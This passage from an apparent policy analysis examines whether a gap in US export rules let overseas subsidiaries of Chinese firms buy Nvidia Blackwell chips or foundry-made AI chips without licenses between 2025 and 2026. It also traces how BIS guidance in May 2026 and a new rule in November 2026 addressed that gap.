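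Other outlets made the estimate sound firmer. In June 2026, Asia Times attributed the single source's estimate to "industry estimates cited by Reuters" and stated as fact that many Chinese firms had rushed to buy Nvidia chips in Singapore and Malaysia. Tom's Hardware stated that Chinese firms had bought chips through subsidiaries, but this is weak support for the claim because the site credited the estimate to the South China Morning Post, which had probably carried the Reuters story. Freifeld and Potkin had written only that the chips "may have been making their way" to such subsidiaries.

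Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, went further than Reuters. On the day of the guidance, he wrote that Chinese companies had been buying the chips, "very likely at scale." McGuire knows the subject well, but the posts quoted in the press contain no shipment data, and "very likely" suggests he was inferring the purchases. In another, more cautious post, he wrote that BIS had "potentially inadvertently allowed" them.

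### Evidence that sellers did not use the gap

An Nvidia spokesperson told Hawkins that the loophole was a "social media story" and "not a live issue for our ecosystem," and that Nvidia's partners had consistently operated as though no loophole existed.

Nvidia had reason to say this, because it would have faced questions from Congress and perhaps tighter controls if its partners had sold many chips to Chinese subsidiaries. It also cannot be sure what every distributor did.

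But Nvidia's statement is consistent with what it told investors in its May 2026 quarterly report, published before the guidance. Nvidia wrote there, in the present tense, that its more powerful products, including the B200, need a license if the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country. This is modest evidence, because companies tend to copy such passages from one report to the next. Still, a server company that looked to Nvidia for advice on the rules would have found no sign that the requirement had lapsed.

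The license applications for Alibaba in Malaysia are further evidence that some sellers did not rely on the gap. They also show that a seller willing to ship without a license would have had at least one large Chinese company as a potential customer in a country where the gap mattered.

Two obstacles would have limited any rush to buy. Few people seem to have noticed the gap, since law firms did not mention it in their public alerts. AI chips were also scarce. Nvidia warned investors that its manufacturing lead times had sometimes exceeded twelve months, so a company that placed a large order in the summer of 2025 might not have received all of it before the guidance came out. Distributors with chips in stock could have delivered faster.

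Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that trade lawyers and industry insiders expected the guidance to have limited effects. This could mean that few companies had relied on the gap. But the guidance would also have had little effect on Chinese companies that mostly rented computing power or had already bought the chips they needed, because BIS let data centers keep using their chips.

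*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, treated that permission as a sign that American firms had illicitly sold chips to Chinese ones. This inference is weak because BIS might have included the permission as a precaution, without knowing of any particular sale.

Hawkins was more careful than most, writing five days after the guidance that it was "unclear whether any such sales actually occurred." The administration was still checking at the time.

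### What trade figures cannot show

Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap could explain a 366 percent increase in AI chip shipments to Malaysia in 2025. The article does not identify the data behind this figure or the months and products it covers, so readers cannot check it. A large percentage increase can also be misleading if the starting figure was small. FDD pointed to a surge in purchase orders from Southeast Asia, but noted that the region was in the middle of a data center boom.

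Even good customs data would not show how many chips went to offshore subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Published trade statistics give the value of goods by product category and country, but do not identify the buyer or its ultimate parent. The categories are also much broader than the US controls, so an ordinary server and one full of B200s can fall in the same category. A server that goes from Taiwan to Singapore and then to Malaysia may appear in both Singapore's and Malaysia's import figures.

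Figures for Singapore have caused particular confusion because Nvidia used to report its sales by billing location, and many international companies receive invoices in Singapore for goods shipped elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that customers based in the United States accounted for more than 99 percent of the revenue from controlled data center chips billed there. A large Singapore figure in Nvidia's older accounts is therefore almost no evidence of how many chips reached the country.

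Nvidia now reports revenue by where its direct customers are headquartered, which has a different problem. If a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia buys from a Taiwanese server company, the chips count as Taiwanese revenue. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion of revenue in the year to January 2026. Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its data center revenue from them was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The remaining 24 percent, for end customers elsewhere, comes to at most about $10 billion.

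That figure is an upper limit for the rest of the world, including Japan, India and the Gulf, so Chinese subsidiaries could account for only part of it. But it excludes chips that passed through server companies headquartered elsewhere, including American ones. The year it covers also began more than three months before the disputed gap.

Nvidia's accounts for that year also include $19.7 billion from customers headquartered in China. The figure covers all of Nvidia's products, including gaming chips that need no license, and $4.6 billion of it came from older data center chips sold to China in the first quarter. It is therefore not evidence of Blackwell sales to those customers' subsidiaries.

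The investment firm Culper Research made a much bolder claim, that China accounted for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue that year, or over $32 billion. Culper had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, so it stood to gain if investors believed the claim. Its estimate also combined illegal diversion with sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries, so even if the total were right, it would not show how much went to Chinese subsidiaries.

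### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies could use chips in Southeast Asia without buying any. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in 32 server racks owned by an Indonesian company, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed in 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The headquarters requirement would not have covered the purchase of these chips, because their owner was Indonesian.

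This practice was older than the disputed gap. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia servers there, according to another Wall Street Journal report, which Fortune (2025) summarized. BIS announced two months later that it would stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

Smugglers also used Southeast Asia as a route into China. On June 1, 2026, the day after the guidance, Senator Warren listed several cases in a letter to Nvidia published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Prosecutors had charged three people linked to the American server company Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $510 million worth of servers to China. Another case involved actual and attempted exports of $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Warren also cited reports that chips had reached Alibaba through a company in Thailand.

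All of these sums are much larger than those researchers can find in public records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS wrote that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

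Chips that end up in mainland China are not evidence that anyone used the gap, because sellers needed a license to send them there under every seriously defended reading of the rules. Malaysian and Thai import figures don't isolate use of the gap either. They include servers that local companies buy and rent out, as well as any that pass through customs there on the way to being smuggled, which didn't depend on the gap.

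### Aivres and Megaspeed

The most detailed evidence about large shipments concerns Aivres, a California server maker with ties to the Chinese company Inspur. BIS put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 but did not list Aivres. According to a New York Times investigation that Asia Times summarized in September 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips, and Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers. The reporters reviewed thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts.

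The permissive reading applied to companies like Aivres, which assembles servers and shipped Blackwell chips to the relevant region. Most of those shipments probably fell within the disputed gap, because Nvidia began delivering Blackwell chips in large numbers only around the start of 2025. At $40,000 to $50,000 per chip, $3 billion would buy 60,000 to 75,000 chips.

The buyers of the servers are unknown. If they were subsidiaries of ByteDance or Alibaba, these would be the sales in dispute. If local data center companies bought the servers and rented them out, the headquarters requirement did not apply. Asia Times described the rental of remote access as "the arrangement at the center of the Aivres dispute," which suggests much of the computing power was rented. An Nvidia spokesman said the company does not support diversion and works with its partners to make sure sales follow US rules.

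Aivres did not need the gap to get its own chips, because its purchases within the United States are not exports. The Wall Street Journal reported that Inspur owned 33 percent of Aivres. When a shareholder counts as a parent is an unanswered question, but the answer does not affect those purchases.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, was a customer of Aivres. It got its Nvidia hardware from Aivres, not directly from Nvidia, according to APH Networks' *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. C4ADS put Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025 and found a complicated group of owners with possible ties to China. According to Culper, Nvidia has repeatedly vouched for Megaspeed.

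If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, sellers who knew this needed a license from November 2023, and the gap could have helped them only with deliveries after May 13, 2025. But Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a government account in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). That was within seven weeks of the May announcement, so much of the $4.6 billion was probably spent before it. Megaspeed is better evidence that the ownership test was hard to enforce while everyone agreed it applied.

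### Investigations since May 2026

Democrats in Congress began asking questions immediately. On June 2, Senators Warren and Andy Kim accused the administration of policies that might have let advanced chips reach Chinese-headquartered companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). They also wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify before the Senate Banking Committee (BTW Media, *Commerce closes AI chip overseas subsidiary loophole*). Warren's June 1 letter to Nvidia had asked about smuggling and the board's oversight of it, but not about sales to Chinese subsidiaries outside China.

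Later inquiries have mostly been about other routes. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August BIS was studying how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad. On November 12, a group of senators urged the Commerce Department to deal with remote access, smuggling and the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which may include Aivres.

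The Megaspeed investigation began before the disputed gap. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 after identifying a possible diversion of chips, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. BIS agents visited a site in Singapore with local police that June, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026, senior House Democrats asked Lutnick to say by December 1 whether anyone had halted the inquiry and whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators. The Justice Department's public statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials.

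Company disclosures have added little. In its August 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia described the headquarters requirement in the same words it had used in May. It also said that complex US export rules had led foreign governments to investigate sales of its products, but did not identify the governments or the sales.

As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have published the results of the administration's review or announced a penalty for a sale that depended on the gap. No public source identifies a Chinese subsidiary that bought Blackwell servers without a license during those twelve and a half months. Chinese companies wanted so much computing power in Southeast Asia that it would be surprising if no such sales took place, but the evidence does not support any particular number.

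BIS may not know the number either. Exporters file shipping data with the US government when goods leave the United States, but not when a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia. For those shipments, BIS would normally learn who the buyer was from a license application, and a seller who relied on the gap would not have filed one. To find out what happened, BIS would have to get sales records from the server companies and distributors and then trace the owners of each buyer.

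## The same question for chip factories

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. The anonymous memo of May 29, 2026, claimed that the May 2025 announcement also allowed manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung to make advanced chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies without a license. BIS had tried to block a similar route in January 2025, after chips made by TSMC ended up in Huawei's AI processors.

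### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. In October 2024, researchers at TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key part of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C processors, although Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. TSMC's customer was Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, which ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. John Moolenaar gave this account in an August 2026 letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), which he chairs. He wrote that millions of chips were involved and that TSMC faced a possible $1 billion penalty.

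A customer could get around the license requirement for Chinese companies by lying to the foundry about how powerful its chip was and who would use it.

In 2023 BIS had told foundries that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory was a red flag for such orders. It later found that some chips with fewer transistors also exceeded its limits. A customer could also order a chip just below the threshold and have another company build it into a more powerful product. The foundry might not be able to check, because its contract could forbid it to analyze the design file. Even with the file, a chip's performance is hard to work out.

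### What a foundry has to presume

The result was the foundry due diligence rule, formally BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS published it on January 16, 2025, and foundries had to comply from January 31. The rule also covers the companies that package and test chips after the foundry has made them. It works like this:

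1. The foundry checks how it is making the chip. The rule applies to logic chips, which process data, if they use "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced manufacturing technology, or a non-planar (three-dimensional) transistor design.
2. If the chip meets that test, the foundry has to presume that it is a 3A090.a item designed or marketed for data centers, whatever the customer says.
3. The foundry can overcome the presumption in one of three ways, which depend on who designed the chip or who packages it.
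4. If it can't, it has to follow all the rules for 3A090.a items, including any license requirement.

The words "designed or marketed for data centers" matter because the worldwide license requirement does not cover some .a chips meant for other uses, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff pointed out. Without those words, a customer could have said its chip was for gaming.

The presumption covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI. CSIS warned that a foundry might be unable to export a chip below the performance limits because no reliable party could vouch for it. The three ways to overcome the presumption are supposed to prevent this in most cases.

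The easiest way is to have a trusted designer. BIS listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. Other designers can count as "authorized" if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, A:1 and A:5. They can't be located in Macau or a D:5 country, or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. Authorized status was meant to be temporary. After a deadline, originally April 13, 2026, a designer would be authorized only for 180 days after applying for approval.

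A foundry can also package the chip itself, outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. One of 24 approved packaging companies, including TSMC and Samsung, can instead package the chip and make the same attestation.

The foundry does not have to count transistors or trust the designer's figure. It multiplies the area of the die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer, by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. Suppose that number is 100 million:

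- One 250 mm² die: 250 × 100 million = **25 billion**, below the limit
- Two such dies in one package: 2 × 25 billion = **50 billion**, above the limit

The rule depends heavily on packaging because the company that joins the dies sees the finished product, while a foundry that sells them separately sees two orders that look harmless.

Overcoming the presumption does not change what the chip is. Nvidia is an approved designer, but its B200 is still a .a item.

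### Why the presumption needed another rule

The presumption determines how a foundry must classify a chip, but whether the chip needs a license depends on the customer and the destination. For a customer in Malaysia or Singapore with no known Chinese parent, the only general license requirement for .a items was the worldwide one in section 742.6, which came from the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS wrote in the foundry rule that this provision "works in conjunction with" the presumption.

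Suppose a small Singaporean design firm orders a chip with 45 billion transistors from TSMC. The firm is neither approved nor authorized, and the chip is over the transistor limit, so TSMC has to presume that the chip is a .a item, meaning a powerful AI chip. With the worldwide requirement in force, TSMC would need a license, and BIS could look into the firm's owners before any chips left the factory. Without that requirement, TSMC could ship the chip despite the presumption, unless it had reason to think the buyer was Chinese.

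The table compares the rules BIS wrote in January 2025 with the rules it said it was enforcing in May 2026. In each case, the foundry cannot overcome the presumption.

| Customer | Rules as written in January 2025 | BIS's position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design firm in Beijing | License required | License required |
| Singapore subsidiary with a known Chinese parent | License required | License required |
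| Singapore firm that hides its Chinese parent | License required | License required, but the foundry has no reason to apply |
| Singapore firm with no Chinese parent | License or exception required | Requirement not enforced |

The May 2026 guidance therefore dealt with the simplest version of the second gap, in which a foundry knowingly makes AI chips for a Chinese company's subsidiary. It did not deal with front companies, which were the reason for the foundry rule. The rule's main advantage was that a foundry did not have to detect the deception, because an unknown designer with a large chip needed a license even if its paperwork looked perfect.

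### Had BIS nullified its own rule?

Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, told Bloomberg that BIS had "arguably nullified" the foundry rule by not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave the foundry rule a crucial legal basis. A BIS official denied that there was a loophole and told Hawkins that the agency had not rescinded any part of the foundry rule. But the presumption could remain in the regulations and still have no effect on most customers outside China, so Khan could be right even if BIS rescinded nothing.

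The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that it had suspended only what was new in the AI Diffusion Rule. That argument weakens its position here, because a license requirement for a Singaporean firm with no known Chinese parent was new. BIS also made no exception for foundries when it described its non-enforcement policy in May 2026.

The compliance dates support the same conclusion. Foundries had to apply the presumption from January 31, 2025, but BIS suspended the AI Diffusion Rule before its compliance date. If the foundry rule depended on the AI Diffusion Rule for its license requirement, that requirement never applied in practice to ordinary customers in Singapore.

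BIS could answer that the foundry rule was a separate rule with its own compliance date, and that the May 2025 press release did not mention it. In the preamble, BIS wrote that the foundry rule itself "imposes a broader license requirement" on foundries and packaging companies. On this view, BIS suspended the worldwide requirement for people who sell servers but kept it for those who make chips. That policy may be sensible, but BIS did not announce it.

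BIS's conduct suggests that it thought the foundry rule still mattered. In April 2026, seven weeks before the memo, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers from April 13 to December 31. BIS cited the worldwide requirement in section 742.6 and expected the extension to lead to 20 more approved designers. It would have had little reason to extend the deadline if it thought the presumption no longer applied. But the extension does not show that BIS would have acted against a foundry for shipping to an unapproved designer in Singapore without a license.

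The foundries seem to have been careful anyway. Moolenaar wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and others had followed the rule since it took effect. They had good reason to follow it, since few companies can make such chips and TSMC already faced a large penalty over Huawei. TSMC declined to comment when Freifeld and Potkin asked about the alleged loophole.

### The letters from Congress

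On June 8, 2026, Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Andy Kim (D-New Jersey) asked Jeffrey Kessler of BIS to directly address custom chip orders from Chinese subsidiaries. They wrote that leaving the gap open would "substantially undermine" every other restriction on China's access to advanced computing, according to The Star's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (2026).

The BIS official had told Bloomberg a few days earlier that the agency was considering more guidance on the foundry rule. On June 17, BIS published *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), which contains a single question. BIS confirmed that its May guidance also covered .z items, such as servers containing .a chips, but wrote nothing about foundries.

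The document's file name, however, began with "fdd-faqs," and FDD is the usual abbreviation for the foundry due diligence rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed this out in a July 17 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) and wrote that BIS had later changed the name without explanation. She also cited a June 23 Politico story headlined "Commerce nixed tighter China guidance for chipmakers." The file name is weak evidence by itself, but together with the headline it suggests that BIS had prepared an answer about foundries and decided not to publish it.

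Warren wrote in her letter that the foundry rule "does not itself require export licenses" and works only if BIS enforces the requirements behind it. Kessler had testified to a House committee on July 14 that a chipmaker would violate US controls if it supplied advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company. Warren replied that he had still not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement. His testimony addressed what happens after a front company has fooled a foundry, but the worldwide requirement was meant to make the foundry apply for a license before supplying the chips.

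She exaggerated when she wrote that BIS had brought back "the very circumstances" that helped Huawei. Sophgo was a Chinese company, and BIS was still enforcing the license requirement for Chinese companies. If the presumption still applied, a foundry that received the same order could no longer rely on Sophgo's description of the chip. The danger was greater with a front company outside China whose owners were hidden.

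Warren gave BIS until August 7 to hand over its letters and advisory opinions to foundries since May 2025, its records of license applications, the foundries' quarterly reports and all drafts of the June document. As the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, she has a right to such information under the Export Control Reform Act. The license records would be especially useful. If foundries had applied for licenses for customers with no known Chinese parent and BIS had processed the applications normally, Khan's argument would be much weaker in practice.

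Moolenaar wrote to Kessler the day before that deadline. He supported the decision to drop the AI Diffusion Rule, but agreed that it had created an ambiguity about foundries. He suggested that BIS either confirm in guidance that the worldwide requirement still applied to them, or formally rescind the rule and write a separate requirement for foundries into section 744.23. He wrote that many companies already seemed to read the rules in the stricter way, but that guidance would stop others from using the ambiguity as cover. Even the committee's web page about the letter, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), confuses the two rules. It states that BIS had rolled the foundry controls into the AI Diffusion Rule in 2024, but BIS issued two separate rules in January 2025.

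Moolenaar also asked whether BIS had found any chips that reached China because a foundry ignored the rule. No such case appears to be public. The Politico story, as Warren quoted it, said only that the gap "may be allowing an unknown number" of advanced chips to reach Beijing.

BIS does not appear to have published the separate foundry guidance it was considering. In early December 2026, its home page listed only the November rule and a Q&A about it.

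이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, published in South Korea's Electronic Times, that the November 2026 rule stopped some designers from using either of the two ways to overcome the presumption with a transistor count. The change covers designers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in, a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of five others, including Singapore and Malaysia. These designers now have to be approved or authorized, so a front company in Singapore can no longer avoid the presumption by keeping its chip below 30 billion transistors.

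## How the gap was closed in May and November 2026

BIS ended the uncertainty in two steps. On Sunday, May 31, 2026, two days after the date on the "floodgates" memo, it posted a short notice that it was still enforcing the headquarters requirement for .a items. The notice did not change the regulations. BIS amended them on November 19, when it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and added controls on five more countries and on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

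### What BIS wrote on May 31

In the first paragraph of the guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it wanted "to clarify" that sellers need a license to supply advanced computing items to a company with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company is located. An agency can explain an existing requirement in a notice, but it normally has to amend its regulations to create a new one. If BIS was only clarifying a requirement, that requirement had also applied to every sale since May 2025.

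The guidance's opening paragraph mentions only exports, although a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport. Hogan Lovells read the guidance as also covering reexports and in-country transfers. That reading is almost certainly right, because the requirement BIS relied on covers items going "to or within" any destination.

In the second paragraph, BIS traced the requirement from section 744.23 to section 742.6. The disputed part is the last sentence, where BIS wrote that in May 2025 it had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements." Crowell & Moring repeated that description, but Hogan Lovells wrote that BIS had told its officials not to enforce the rule, without limiting this to the new requirements.

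BIS then said it had "recently" received questions about whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for .a items when the buyer was in a country that had not needed a license before the AI Diffusion Rule. That describes Malaysia but not Saudi Arabia. BIS therefore addressed only the narrow version of the argument that the requirement had lapsed.

BIS answered yes, citing the worldwide requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), which it said "continues to apply" to companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau. BIS would continue not to enforce the same requirement for other buyers, although the paragraph's text did not distinguish between the two groups.

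BIS gave no examples of enforcing the requirement over the previous year, such as a license it had refused for a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia or a seller it had warned. Either would have been good support for the words "still" and "continues."

The fourth paragraph covers data centers that already had the chips. In the last paragraph, BIS pointed readers to the sections of the EAR on license applications and voluntary self-disclosures. BIS did not say that anyone had violations to disclose, but Crowell & Moring responded by advising companies with possible past violations to check whether they were eligible for voluntary self-disclosure.

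### General Prohibition 10 and the data centers

The EAR contain ten general prohibitions, most of which restrict where items can be sent, who can receive them and what they can be used for. General Prohibition 10, which bans knowingly dealing in items involved in a violation, also applies after delivery. It covers selling, transferring, financing, transporting, storing, loaning, using, servicing and disposing of the item.

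Here is how this could have affected a data center, if BIS was right about the law:

1. In September 2025, a distributor sells 50 Blackwell servers to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia without a license. Both believe that the sale is legal.
2. On June 1, 2026, the subsidiary's managers read the guidance and learn that the sale needed a license.
3. They now have "knowledge" of a violation, so each further day of running the servers could be a violation of their own.

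The prohibition also covers storing and disposing of the servers, so switching them off would not have solved the problem. The usual remedy is to ask BIS for permission to keep using the servers, under a procedure in section 764.5, which deals with voluntary self-disclosures. If many data centers had been in this position, BIS would have had to handle many requests at once.

BIS avoided that by letting "bona fide operators of data centers" continue to use, store, dispose of and service the items "until further notice," as long as they otherwise complied with the EAR.

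BIS did not mention General Prohibition 10, and the lawyers who made the connection were cautious. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* says the permission "seems to provide relief" from the prohibition. Hogan Lovells thought BIS was "suggesting" that continued use would not violate it. They had reason to be cautious, because BIS wrote only that operators did not have to stop "because of this guidance." Read literally, that leaves open whether General Prohibition 10, a separate regulation, might require them to stop. Still, BIS could hardly punish a company for doing what the notice appeared to allow.

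BIS also did not define "bona fide operator" or give a timeline for further guidance, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Baker McKenzie thought the term could cover several kinds of businesses. One company may own the servers in a data center, another may own the building, and a third may run the machines under contract. An outside repair firm may also service the servers, but it probably would not count as an operator.

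It is less clear whether the permission covers Chinese subsidiaries themselves. A locally owned Malaysian company that had bought servers for its own business did not need the permission, because BIS was not enforcing the worldwide requirement against sales to it. The businesses that needed it were mainly Chinese-owned data centers and local companies that housed or ran servers for a Chinese owner. If "bona fide" excludes every company with a Chinese parent, the permission helps only those local companies. Otherwise, BIS let Chinese subsidiaries keep chips that, by its own account, they should never have received. FDD read the guidance in this broader way, as allowing firms that had bought items without a license to keep operating them. The most sensible reading is probably in between, with "bona fide" excluding buyers who hid their ownership or knew that the seller needed a license, but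 BIS has not confirmed this.

The permission also covers fewer activities than the prohibition. BIS listed use, storage, disposal and servicing, but not selling, transferring or financing. A bank asked to lend against the servers, or an investor who wanted to buy the whole data center, got no clear assurance. "Disposal" might include a sale, but a sale to another Chinese-headquartered company would be a new transfer that needs its own license.

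The permission does not cover growth either. Baker McKenzie advised operators to recheck their obligations, including those under the May 2025 policy statement on AI training, whenever they took on new clients or added capacity. A Chinese subsidiary with 50 Blackwell servers could perhaps keep them, but its supplier needed a license to provide any more.

### The June 17 answer about servers

In the key passage of the guidance, BIS had referred to ".a" advanced computing items. Someone looking for a new gap could have argued that this covered only items whose classification ends in ".a", namely the chips in 3A090.a and the computers in 4A090.a, and so left out the many finished servers with codes such as 5A992.z.1.

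BIS rejected that argument on June 17, answering that the guidance applied to .a chips and to all other advanced computing items that contain them, including the related .z items. It noted that the guidance's second paragraph had already defined advanced computing items to include the .z paragraphs. Hogan Lovells had read the guidance that way from the start.

The answer was short but important, because Chinese subsidiaries mostly want complete servers. If the guidance had covered bare chips and left out many of the servers built around them, it would have missed much of the trade it was meant to address. But BIS took up none of the other points that lawyers had raised, such as the meaning of "bona fide operators."

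It also left "ultimate parent" undefined. Baker McKenzie noted that in one sentence of the May guidance, BIS referred to entities that have "ultimate parent companies," in the plural. This is weak evidence that a company can have more than one ultimate parent, since BIS may have used the plural only to match "entities."

### Reactions to the guidance

Press coverage presented the notice as a new restriction. *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, a Reuters report carried by NTD, called it "unexpected" and listed the chips it affected, including Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Rubin processors and AMD's MI350X. Trade lawyers mostly saw it as a clarification. Crowell & Moring wrote that the original requirement "remains in full force," and Rosenbaum and Levitt warned exporters not to treat the non-enforcement policy as a "blanket safe harbor." Liu said the guidance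 was "not exactly" a new restriction.

China's Commerce Ministry responded that Washington was misusing its export controls and upsetting the world's supply of chips, Liu reported. This is not evidence that Chinese companies had been using the gap, because China has objected to US chip controls in similar terms for years, including controls that nobody thought had lapsed.

Representative John Moolenaar welcomed what his committee, the House Select Committee on China, called a "decision to block the sale" of controlled chips to Chinese companies abroad. In the committee's June 2 statement, he argued that a Chinese company is subject to the Chinese Communist Party's national security laws wherever it operates, so it should not get chips that its parent cannot legally buy. That is a good argument for having a headquarters requirement, but it has no bearing on whether the requirement was in effect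 the week before. In an August letter to Jeffrey Kessler about foundries, Moolenaar thanked BIS for having acted to "clarify guidance," according to the committee. That wording was much closer to BIS's own account than "close this loophole" had been.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim blamed the administration for any sales that had taken place. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure*, they said Commerce could close the loophole "today" by issuing "clear and comprehensive guidance." BIS had just issued guidance, so they evidently thought it was not enough. They were partly right, because BIS had to explain two weeks later that the guidance covered servers, and the guidance never dealt with the foundries.

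The politicians had reasons to describe the notice as they did rather than accept BIS's position that no loophole had existed. Moolenaar could credit a Republican administration with closing a loophole, and the Democrats could blame that administration for having opened it.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS was ignoring most of a regulation it had left in force, and the guidance could not fix that underlying problem. Doing so required a new rule, which BIS announced in a press release dated November 15, filed for public inspection on November 16 and put into effect on November 19. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

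BIS (2026) said in the press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules had "AI," but it is still about the same chips.

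In the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, several of its license exceptions, and its controls on AI model weights. Morrison Foerster described this as removing "most" of the older rule. BIS kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. A server built in Taiwan therefore remains subject to US law wherever it goes, but the seller no longer automatically needs a license.

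With the worldwide requirement gone, BIS restored the earlier license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The regulations again had a separate control on shipments of .a items to China, which only the worldwide requirement had covered since January 2025.

### The five countries

BIS also required a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this destination control after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the rule could face import restrictions or a worse status under US export controls.

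Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the five-country requirement if the seller meets certain reporting conditions. An American cloud company can therefore still equip a data center in Malaysia without a license under this provision.

The next table shows how the new rule applies to an order of ten B200 servers for the buyer's own use, assuming that the seller knows who owns the buyer and that no other control, such as the Entity List, applies.

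| Buyer | Data center in Malaysia | Data center in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Locally owned company | License required | No license required |
| Company headquartered in the United States, with no foreign parent | No license required if the reporting conditions are met | No license required |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | License required | License required by the headquarters requirement |

For the Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia, the outcome is what BIS said it had always been. In practice, the change affects locally owned companies there, which now have to wait for BIS's approval because of what other companies in their country might do with the chips.

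In return, BIS can examine the ownership documents of any non-exempt buyer there before the servers ship, even if a front company has deceived the seller.

### Where the headquarters requirement now sits

BIS confirmed in the preamble to the November rule that the headquarters requirement applies "at present," but did not cite a section of the EAR for it.

For .a items, the requirement is most likely in section 744.23(a)(3)(i), where it started. The AI Diffusion Rule had narrowed that paragraph to .b items, as BIS's pre-November text shows, so rescinding that rule's "regulatory changes" should have restored the .a items. The requirement would then depend on "knowledge" again, as it did in 2023, because that condition applies to the whole section.

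This is an inference from BIS's description. BIS did not undo every change, and it might instead have written the headquarters requirement into section 742.6, where BIS had placed it in the May guidance. A seller could then be liable without knowing about the Chinese parent. Exporters can find out by checking whether the current section 744.23(a)(3)(i) lists 3A090.a and 4A090.a. If it does, the "knowledge" condition applies.

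The location hardly matters for Malaysia, because exports there now require a license because of the country itself. It matters in countries on neither list, such as Japan. The United Arab Emirates appears to be another, since by August 2026 it was no longer in any of the D groups and was not among the five countries BIS named. In those countries, the location determines whether BIS could fine a careful seller who was fooled by forged ownership documents.

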